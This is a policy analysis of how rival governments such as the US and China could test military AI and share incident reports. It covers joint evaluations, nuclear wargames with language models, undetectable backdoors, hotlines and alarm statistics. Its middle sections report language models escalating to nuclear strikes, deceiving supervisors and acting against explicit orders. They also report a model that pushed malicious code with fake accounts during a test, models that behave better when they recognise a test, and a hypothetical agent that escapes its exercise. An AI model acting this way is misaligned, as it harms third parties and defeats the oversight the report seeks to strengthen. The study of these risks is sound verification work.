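Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's abilities. An AI company usually wants a high score, but a host whose treaty limits what its software can do wants a low one, and can get it by supplying poor instructions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends always scoring every system the same way but allows the instructions to differ, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. As a starting point, the guidance suggests refining the instructions on 70–80% of the test items and keeping the rest for the final score.

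Keeping test questions or answers private makes it harder for a developer to train on them. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for being open about methods while withholding sensitive test data, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). When the countries are rivals, the inspector's questions can be as secret as the host's software. A realistic radar picture of an American bomber would help Chinese engineers detect one, so American inspectors would probably use artificial pictures, which are less like what the battery's radar picks up in service.

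The governments could each write half of a large pool of scenarios, exchange hashes of their halves, and draw scenarios at random on the day of the test. The hashes would stop either side from changing its scenarios after seeing the other's system. The host would see each scenario as its machine processed it, so the inspectors could use each one only once.

### What partners found when they ran the same tests

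The closest trial of shared testing comes from the network behind that guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members are partners, and they tested civilian models.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the same openly published model, Llama-3.1 405B. The table gives results from *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since been renamed. The reading score, F1, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

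| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes' mathematics scores at first differed by up to 6.5 points, far more than the stated margins of error. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to the program that extracted the final answer from the text. If the limit cuts off an answer before its last line, for example, the answer is marked wrong even if the calculation was correct. The institutes found these causes by sharing code and output logs and reading the transcripts together, which two rival militaries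 would be reluctant to do.

In the reading test, the same model scored nearly ten points higher for the American team, which had spent more time on its instructions, than for the British team. Neither team had made a mistake. If a treaty had capped this ability at 80, the model would have been legal by the British result but illegal by the American one.

Language caused different problems. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two other open models in ten languages, with prompts that sought help with crimes or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Native speakers and a third model each judged whether the answers were acceptable. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 10.6% of the Mandarin ones and no more than 5% of the English ones. In the most common disagreement, the judging model accepted an answer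 that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

Even a perfectly translated test question can have a different right answer in another country. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt could not test this for Canadian users. A military test would have the same problem with the law of the sea. China requires foreign warships to get permission before entering its territorial waters, while the United States considers peaceful passage lawful without it. A scenario in which a warship enters peacefully without permission would need a different answer key in each country, or the negotiators would have to leave it out.

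The network's next exercise, in 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Some of the failures had little to do with safety. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that needed it, so the tool broke. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and the scoring rules counted some of these failures against them. An agent could therefore score low because it was bad at the tasks, even if it wasn't dangerous.

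The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers more often than in the earlier exercise, on 15–41% of tasks depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. If an American and a Chinese system behaved identically, an automatic judge with that bias would give the Chinese one a lower score.

In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, the European Union and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on cybersecurity puzzles. The choice of puzzles mattered most, with Model E succeeding in about 68% of attempts on one set and 11% on the other. The settings mattered too, and "equal conditions" are hard to define because the same setting can affect two models differently. When the testers raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier set fell by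 39%. Model F was much less sensitive to temperature, probably because its other settings already limited how far its output could vary.

Taking away one programming tool lowered the success rates only slightly, because both models found workarounds. But on the easier set, Model E generated about 13 times as much text as before, and Model F about 120 times as much. A battery with two minutes to respond might not have time for a workaround.

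The test equipment also had faults. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A misnamed file in one puzzle caused four failures in ten attempts. Similar faults in a shared military test could penalise one country's system more than the other's, and the disadvantaged country would suspect they were deliberate.

These exercises probably understate the difficulty for rivals, since the participants trusted one another and had no reason to cheat. NAAIMES also excludes from its guidance tests of agents and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a particular way, which are the two kinds a military check most needs. The network intends to work on agents next. A government worried about its rival's battery wants to know how the system is likely to behave, which is harder to measure.

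### Wargames with language models

A language model could advise commanders on what to do in a crisis, which is a broader task than a battery's targeting software performs. Researchers study the risk of escalation by having models lead countries in simulated conflicts.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. In each game, eight copies of one model each led a fictional nation for 14 turns. They could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, every model showed statistically significant escalation early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions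 were more common than escalating ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

The study's scoring rule shows how much such choices can affect the result. It gave 12 points for each non-violent escalation and 60 for each nuclear one. A nation that made six non-violent escalations would score 72, so an inspector who compared only totals would rate it more dangerous than a nation whose only escalation was a single nuclear attack.

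Those models are now outdated, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer ones, including OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They found that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive their supervisors without being told to, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. The models sometimes launched a nuclear strike after a supervisor had forbidden it.

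In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. Developers have since replaced these models, so a shared test would have to be run again on whatever version a military proposed to use.

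The games in the earlier two studies show that a model can choose escalation when researchers give it a country to lead and a list of actions that includes nuclear war. They do not show how often it would do so as an adviser with a different prompt, and a model that recommends a strike still cannot launch one if the firing unit needs two officers' keys. Fujimoto and Benz therefore go too far when they conclude from these studies that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries used such models. But the results are a good reason to test advisory systems in the form that staff will use, with the same prompt and kinds of report. Negotiators would also need to know how often human staff escalate in the same games before they could set a limit.

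### Behaviour that changes in a test

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had left internet access on, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

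The institute then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often wrote in its reasoning that the targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Stating that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Results were similar for models from other companies.

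Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations but more often said they were in a test. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An inspector would need to know which, because good behaviour that depends on signs of a test may disappear without them.

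Checking a model's output for remarks about tests is not enough to tell whether it recognized one. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognize a test and respond to it without mentioning it, and that measuring this unstated recognition is an open research problem.

A host could also deliberately design the software to recognize when it is being tested. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A battery's software could look for the inspectors' test machine, or for radar pictures that are slightly too clean. The inspectors could make this harder by mixing staged pictures with recordings from the battery's real operations and comparing the software's responses, but the host would probably release few such recordings.

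### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant some backdoors that no feasible test will find. Its two main results rest on different assumptions.

A host can use a digital signature to build a backdoor that is provably hidden from an inspector who can only send inputs and see outputs. The host adds a step that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the host has chosen. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. In the battery, the signature could be faint noise spread across a radar picture. To set off the backdoor, an inspector would have to forge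 a signature, because no realistic number of test pictures would contain a valid one by chance. The proof assumes that a secure signature scheme exists and that the inspector's computing power is limited. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are little help to the inspector, because the host can choose any scheme that remains secure.

This construction is much easier to detect for an inspector who can read the model's code and weights, since the signature check is part of the program. In the other result, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the code, the weights and the training data. The host plants it by tampering with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, and it covers only some simple kinds of model. It neither proves nor rules out that a host could hide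 a backdoor this well in a large language model or a modern image classifier.

Both results leave open the possibility that some backdoors are detectable, and inspectors may find one left by a careless host. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that enough testing will expose any hidden mode. For the battery, more test pictures would help inspectors find accidental faults but not a well-built backdoor.

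Inspectors could examine the model's internal workings instead of its answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and have moved towards work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic's own monitoring already builds on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also has full access to its own models, whereas an inspector would be examining a rival's secret weights, and the rival might have trained the model to mislead the tools.

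### What a passed test supports

Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements such as the neutron count, but Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent that would reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. Their closest comparison is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They attribute this to biological research being widespread, involving many private companies and mostly having peaceful uses as well. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. They suggest measuring the computing power that goes into military AI instead, and think it may track risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Nobody has yet tested that idea, and even a strong link between computing power and risk would not show what a particular battery would do.

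No test can certify a whole model as safe. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar judgement about audits of AI companies. They define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest. A rival military has more reason to deceive than a company does, and it controls the site where the tests are run.

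But a shared check can ask for less. Suppose the rule is that the battery's software must recommend firing at an airliner less than once in 1,000 times. The inspectors draw n pictures of airliners at random from the agreed pool, and the software makes no such recommendation. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p of roughly 3/n. With 3,000 pictures, p is about 1 in 1,000, so the test just supports the claim. With 500 pictures, p is about 1 in 170, and the claim remains unproven even though the software made no mistakes.

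The result holds only for pictures like those in the pool, for the registered version with the settings used in the test, and for software that neither recognises that it is being tested nor contains a trigger. Inspectors can check the version and settings with the methods described earlier, but they have to take much of the rest on trust.

Failed tests are more informative than passed ones. If the software recommends firing at an airliner, and does so again when both sides repeat the run on a jointly guarded machine, engineers from both countries have seen the same fault. The host might object that the software had treated the scenario as a drill, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A failure would therefore be a good reason to keep a version out of service, but the officers'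 keys should not be removed from the console just because a version passed.

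## Reviewing threats and incidents together

American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that if an AI agent broke into a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). By comparison, inspectors can take months to prepare a test of a missile battery. After such a break-in, the two governments would need a combined threat review, in which both examine the incident and compare their assessments.

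A hypothetical case shows what such a review involves. A Chinese military laboratory builds an AI agent to probe China's own networks for weaknesses. During an exercise, the agent gets onto the internet, breaks into an American command network in the Pacific and shuts down three message relays. American officers see an intrusion from Chinese addresses. Chinese officers see their agent taking instructions from a server in Virginia and suspect that American intelligence has hijacked it. The agent rented the server itself, and neither government ordered any of this. It is plausible that an agent could leave an exercise this way, because the OpenAI model that entered an Australian government service in June 2026 had also left one.

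| Step | What each side would have to supply | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | A short notice with the time, the network affected and a level on a common incident scale | The duty officer waits for permission to send it |
| Authenticate | Proof that the notice came from the other government | The agent forges a notice |
| Share data | Logs with reliable timestamps and provenance, meaning where each record came from and what has processed it since | The clocks disagree, or the logs expose secret defences |
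| Translate terms | An agreed meaning for each field and each word | "Unauthorised" covers different things in the two languages |
| Compare assessments | Each side's confidence as a number, with the evidence behind it | Two systems repeat one error and seem to confirm each other |
| Respond | A record of each countermeasure and who or what ordered it | An automatic defence looks like retaliation |

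### What the official channel covers

Lonergan traces the official incident channel to a meeting in New York before Xi's September visit, where American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent described a direct alert channel for serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, he said each government would swiftly report a serious incident involving its own models.

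That wording puts the burden of reporting on the country that built the agent. In the hypothetical case, Beijing would have to report a failure at a military laboratory before its own officers understood what had happened. The Americans, who would notice the damage first, might have no agreed right to an answer if they asked about it.

The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* calls the channel "nuclear-hotline-style". The 1963 agreement on the Washington–Moscow hotline had a published annex that specified the cable route, the teleprinters and the encoding method. Washington and Beijing have published nothing similar for this channel, and even choosing an office to answer it could be difficult. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy with China on AI, and that China has a similar problem.

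The experts' September proposals are more specific. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published them together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, as participants in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protecting energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

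Sisson's rule would not have prevented the invented incident, since nobody decided to start an attack. Jiang's hotline would help more, especially its option to say "still under investigation". An honest duty officer could send that message within five minutes, while it might take days to establish that the incident was "accidental".

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would put the channel in civilian agencies instead, because China has tended to interrupt military contacts when relations worsen. One option they describe pairs the US State Department and its technical partner, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator. The channel would carry technical facts about malfunctions, thefts and loss of control, but would not deal with attribution. The two governments would handle clearly hostile acts by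 a state elsewhere.

The civilian option is probably more durable, but it fits the invented case badly. In the first minutes nobody knows whether the intrusion is a hostile act, so a channel that excludes hostile acts has to accept notices before anyone knows. Karson and Koh also define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response. The loss of three relays might not meet that definition, although it could start a war. Military officers would have the facts, and the diplomats would have to find and telephone them. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a structure with both civilian and military subgroups, which would help the diplomats reach those officers faster.

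### Getting a message through

The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link. Karson and Koh report that a call on the defence link needs 48 hours' notice. American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She believes nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

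A standard form might reduce that problem, though better equipment wouldn't solve it. An officer who fills in six fields under a standing order takes less personal risk than one who has to improvise a conversation with a rival.

The US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the best precedent. The two governments agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, and both began work in 1988. Their staff exchange messages in fixed formats, day and night, about missile launches, inspections and movements of weapons. The messages are mostly routine, and exchanging them regularly keeps the link working and teaches the staff what a normal message looks like. Even after suspending New START in 2023, Russia said it would keep announcing long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Karson and Koh suggest a similar centre for AI.

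The centres have been less useful for cyber incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link for these too, and in October 2016 American officials used it to warn Russia about interference in the US presidential election. By then the stolen emails had been public for months. Russia received the warning, but it could not establish who was responsible or undo the damage.

A notice also has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar crews took for a possible American missile, and Russia's president opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews. In the invented case, the American network's warning software should receive the Chinese notice as data at the same time as the officers, or it will keep reporting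 an unexplained attack.

The recipient must be able to tell that the notice is real, because an agent inside a command network might be able to send a false one. The 1963 hotline connected two countries that would not reveal their ciphers to each other. It used a commercial machine that combined each message with a tape of random characters. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to disclose its military cryptography or trust the other's.

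Washington and Beijing could deliver secret keys in the same way. The sender would use a key to compute a short tag from the notice, and the recipient would recompute the tag with the same key and check that the two match. This method works with either country's hash algorithm and does not need public-key signatures, the kind of cryptography that the December 2026 announcements seem most likely to affect. But both sides hold the key and either could have made the tag, so it can't later prove to a third country which of them wrote the notice. The sender could add an ordinary signature for the archive.

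The hotline's founders understood that misjudgment was a problem as well as communication. Miller (2020) describes the December 1962 American working paper that led to the hotline, which warned that one side may see hostile intent where none exists and mistake an accident for a deliberate act. In a crisis, it added, "erroneous assessments" could lead to a rapid and disproportionate response. Traditional diplomacy was also slow. An article in Lawfare reports that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and the ambassador could only hope that they arrived.

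### Putting two sets of records side by side

For the review, the Americans would need the agent's log, with every instruction it received, the source of each instruction and the version of the model that acted on it. The Chinese would need the log of what reached the relays. Both logs are sensitive because the agent's log would reveal how the Chinese break into networks, and the relays' log would reveal how the Americans detect intruders.

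The two sides could first exchange only hashes of their logs, within minutes and before deciding what to release, so that neither could rewrite its log unnoticed.

Timestamps can mislead even when both clocks work. The American GPS and Chinese BeiDou satellite systems each broadcast their own time, and neither adjusts it for the leap seconds added to civil time since the system started. GPS began counting in 1980 and BeiDou in 2006, so BeiDou time is 14 seconds behind GPS time. Suppose an American log in GPS time shows the first relay failing at 02:10:31, and a Chinese log in BeiDou time shows the laboratory cutting the agent's connection at 02:10:20. The laboratory seems to have lost contact 11 seconds before the damage, which would suggest that somebody else was in control. In GPS time, however, the Chinese entry is 02:10:34, three seconds after the relay failed. Most equipment converts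 to civil time automatically, but each log would still have to include the clock used and its likely error.

Provenance matters because software can make a guess read like a finding. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a September 2026 CNN story that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. An intelligence report said the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, and the US command for the region did not immediately comment.

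If that report had recorded the source of each statement and whether anyone had verified it, an officer could have seen that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot and that nobody had checked it against the original material. The same information would let a rival separate observations from a model's conclusions. A model could state an observation, such as "Relay 1 received a shutdown command from this address at 02:10:31", and a conclusion, such as "a Chinese military unit attacked relay 1", in the same confident tone.

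Allies have struggled to share such records. Under Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon plans to connect selected American sensors, weapons and commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and to link them with partner countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the plan in *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025). Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that after six years the department had made only piecemeal progress, with the armed services working largely in isolation. GAO found several problems that spanned organisations and that nobody was addressing, and warned that the capability would probably arrive slowly and inefficiently, if at all. It recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress, and a way to share lessons. The Pentagon fully accepted two of the three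 recommendations and partly accepted the third.

In May 2025, officials of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks called for stricter data standards, saying that separate regional networks were holding the project back and hindering exchange with allies (Breaking Defense, 2025). Secrecy rules also make sharing harder. Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies* quotes another GAO finding, that the Pentagon has "grappled for years" with classifying space information too highly to share. In the public version of that report, GAO also describes confusion caused by contacts outside the established channels.

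NATO has written common standards for decades. Link 16 fixes the format of a radar track, and another standard sets out the fields of written military messages. Newer standards define a security label and how to attach it to each piece of data, so that a computer can release one field and withhold another. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) describes this idea, called data-centric security, as the basis of the American plan for sharing with partners. Two countries can follow the same standard and still fail to connect, so NATO members hold a large exercise every year to find out whether their systems work together. In Afghanistan, allied forces spent years on separate national networks before they set up a common one in 2010.

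This evidence is discouraging, but CJADC2 attempts far more than an incident review needs. It is meant to connect a large share of US forces in near real time, whereas the United States and China would need to share perhaps twenty fields of data about one incident. That would be much easier to engineer, although secrecy is a harder problem between rivals.

### Data exchanges between former enemies

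The NATO–Russia Cooperative Airspace Initiative was a modest project that began in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to help the two sides deal with hijacked airliners near their borders. Local units sent flight information to coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow, so that each side could see suspicious aircraft on a shared picture and ask about them. In June 2011 Polish, Turkish and Russian fighters practised intercepting aircraft that played the part of hijacked ones, and the system became operational that December, after nine years of preparation. The initiative showed that NATO and Russian equipment could exchange useful flight tracks. NATO stopped the cooperation in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, when the system had been operational for less than three years.

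A temporary centre handled more sensitive data. At the end of 1999, many governments feared that computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900. To guard against a false missile warning, about twenty Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado from late December to mid-January. Together they monitored data from the American early-warning system, and the Russians had direct lines to Moscow. The feared computer failures did not happen, but on 31 December American satellites detected three short-range missiles that Russia had fired at targets in Chechnya. The officers in Colorado could see that the missiles posed no threat to the United States.

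Encouraged by this, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to open a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Each country would supply a few processed facts about every launch it detected, such as the time, the general class of missile and the direction, instead of raw sensor readings. The two governments had chosen a building, but the centre never opened. The obstacles were disputes over taxes, over who would pay if something went wrong during construction and, later, over American missile defences, rather than the data format.

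The planned centre is a better model for the invented case than a merged computer system, because its contributors would have kept their sensors secret and exchanged only the facts that the other side needed. In the Colorado room, an American could also ask a Russian in person what a missile was for, which isn't possible with a written notice. If an AI system translated the conversation, that system would need checking too.

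### Words, probabilities and a common scale

In October 2025, American and Chinese experts still had no agreed glossary of AI terms, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). Brookings explains that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had instead decided on two parallel glossaries, one written by each side. That is a sensible second best, because readers can see where the definitions differ. For an incident notice, the important terms include "attack", "exercise", "unauthorised" and "under control". If the Chinese laboratory had authorised the agent to probe networks, but not American ones, an officer could honestly describe the intrusion as either authorised or unauthorised. The form should therefore ask who started the agent and which targets they had permitted.

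Even close allies define words for probability differently. In American intelligence reports, "likely" means a 55–80% chance and "unlikely" means 20–45%. In British reports, the ranges are 55–75% and 25–35%. An automatic translation between English and Chinese could shift the meaning much further. Each AI system should therefore give its confidence as a number and state which claim the number applies to. A system may assign a 95% probability to the claim that the traffic came from a Chinese address, yet have almost no evidence about who ordered it.

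The number also has to mean the same thing on both sides. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out to be true. Real attacks on command networks are rare, so neither country has enough cases to calibrate its system. The two governments could use invented incidents with known answers, but a system that did well on those might do worse on real ones.

With a common incident scale, duty officers would know how quickly to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear accidents uses numbers from 0 to 7, which can be understood in any language. Japan rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 on the second day, level 5 within a week and level 7 a month later. Countries using an AI scale would have to allow such corrections without assuming that the first rating was a lie.

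Karson and Koh propose a three-tier framework for deciding when to use their channel, and suggest basing the notice on existing civilian schemes, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Those schemes mostly classify harm to people and property, so the three relays would rate very low. A military notice needs a second rating for what the incident affects, with nuclear command ranked highest regardless of the damage.

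### When a second alarm counts

Suppose each country has a system that examines disruptions to its networks and judges whether the other government ordered an attack. The system raises an alarm for 99% of real attacks and 1% of other disruptions. If 1 disruption in 10,000 is a real attack, about 1 alarm in 100 will come from a real attack.

Out of 10,000 disruptions, the one real attack produces 0.99 alarms on average, and the other 9,999 produce 99.99 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%, even though the system is "99% accurate". The table applies the same method when a second system examines the same disruptions.

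| Evidence | Real attacks that produce it | Other disruptions that produce it | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Two alarms, where the second system repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 0.98 | 10.00 | 9% |
| Two alarms from the same data, always right or wrong together | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1% |
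| One alarm, while an independent second system stays silent | 0.01 | 98.99 | 0.01% |

A second alarm raises the chance from 1% to about 50% if the two systems' errors are independent, but leaves it at 1% if both read the same faulty feed. The third row matters most in practice because a small overlap in their errors removes most of the benefit. In the last row, the silence cancels the alarm and returns the chance to 1 in 10,000.

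Incompatible national stacks make it harder to exchange records, but they also reduce the risk of shared mistakes. A Chinese model that runs on Huawei chips and uses Chinese sensors is less likely to repeat an American system's mistakes than a second copy of that system would be. A fully merged warning system would be easier to read, but it could fail all at once.

It is uncertain how far separate development prevents systems from making the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 separate versions of a program for a simple missile interceptor. They ran a million tests and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim,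 Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. American and Chinese systems may also rely on the same commercial satellite pictures, public lists of malicious software or openly published models.

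The 50% figure is therefore an upper limit for most real pairs of systems. A provenance field would help reviewers see whether two alarms came from one source. Sharing data can also destroy the independence that makes it useful, because an American model that has been given the Chinese assessment can no longer provide an independent one. The two sides should exchange hashes of their assessments before sharing the assessments and the data.

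The calculation also assumes that both systems report honestly. That is reasonable when the danger comes from a third party, such as a missile launched by another country or a stolen agent attacking both networks, but in the invented case one side is the suspect. Both a guilty and an innocent government would deny an attack, so a Chinese denial leaves the American estimate at about 1%. Evidence that is hard to fake can change that estimate. Suppose Beijing could supply a convincing log in 90% of real accidents, but could forge one in time after only 5% of real attacks. Receiving such a log would cut the odds of an attack by a factor of 18, to about 1 in 1,800. The 90% and 5% are made up, and specialists would need to estimate the real figures long before any crisis.

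### Data shared, judgement separate

Two governments with the same data can still reach different conclusions. The 1 in 10,000 was a starting assumption about how often disruptions are attacks, made before anyone had examined this one. During a standoff over Taiwan, officers in one capital might think 1 in 100 was more realistic. After the same single alarm, they would put the chance of attack at 50%, while colleagues who kept the original figure would put it at 1%. The two sides cannot use the relay logs to settle which starting figure is right, because that depends on what each side believes about the other's intentions.

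The Colorado centre shared data and left each government to draw its own conclusions, as the planned Moscow centre would have. Experts have occasionally gone further and drawn conclusions jointly. In 2009 the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, published a year-long assessment of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes by a team of American and Russian specialists. Their governments were then arguing over an American plan to put missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. The team agreed that Iran would need six to eight years to build a missile able to carry a one-tonne nuclear warhead 2,000 kilometres, and that the planned defences would not reliably protect Europe. Four months later the Obama administration dropped the plan, but it cited its own intelligence, so the joint report's influence is hard to measure.

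The assessment shows that specialists from rival countries can agree on more than raw facts. But they had a year, relied largely on public information and did not speak for their governments. They were also judging a third country, which neither side had reason to protect. None of this would hold in the first hour after an attack on a command network, when the two governments could expect at most to exchange facts and the estimates each had reached separately. If the estimates differed, each government would at least learn how seriously the other was taking the incident.

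### Responding before anyone is sure

A 1% chance of attack justifies reversible steps to protect the network. The Americans could isolate the three relays, switch to a backup link and block the addresses involved. The Chinese could disconnect the laboratory and cancel the agent's access to the rented server. They might also offer a code to stop the agent, but it would be unwise for an American officer to run a rival's code inside a command network. A list of the agent's addresses and passwords would be safer, because the Americans could act on it with their own tools.

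Each side would have to report these measures as it took them, including the time and whether a person or a program gave the order. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. Bessent's broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding, reported by Reuters, would involve humans in every military decision that uses AI, but network defence is too fast for that. A more practical rule would let software act alone inside its own country's network and require a named officer to approve any action that reaches into the other country's network. This would extend Sisson's proposal from deliberate attacks to counterattacks.

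The first notice should also state when the next one will come, for example in 30 minutes. A fixed time gives commanders a reason to wait and gives the other government's bureaucracy a deadline.

Godek and Elmgren include consultation and review after an incident among the four functions of their proposed dialogue. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. China cancelled these meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A review of the invented case would compare the complete logs, correct the clocks and work out how the agent left its exercise. It might end with a shared check that the laboratory had replaced the faulty version.

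## How much checking is enough

Suppose the Chinese laboratory whose agent shut down the relays announces that it has removed the faulty version from all 1,000 of its computers. American inspectors could confirm this by examining every computer, but no military laboratory would let them. The two governments would have to agree on a number of inspections and on how much doubt the Americans should accept afterwards. They can calculate how much doubt a given number of inspections leaves, but not how much is tolerable.

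### What a random sample can find

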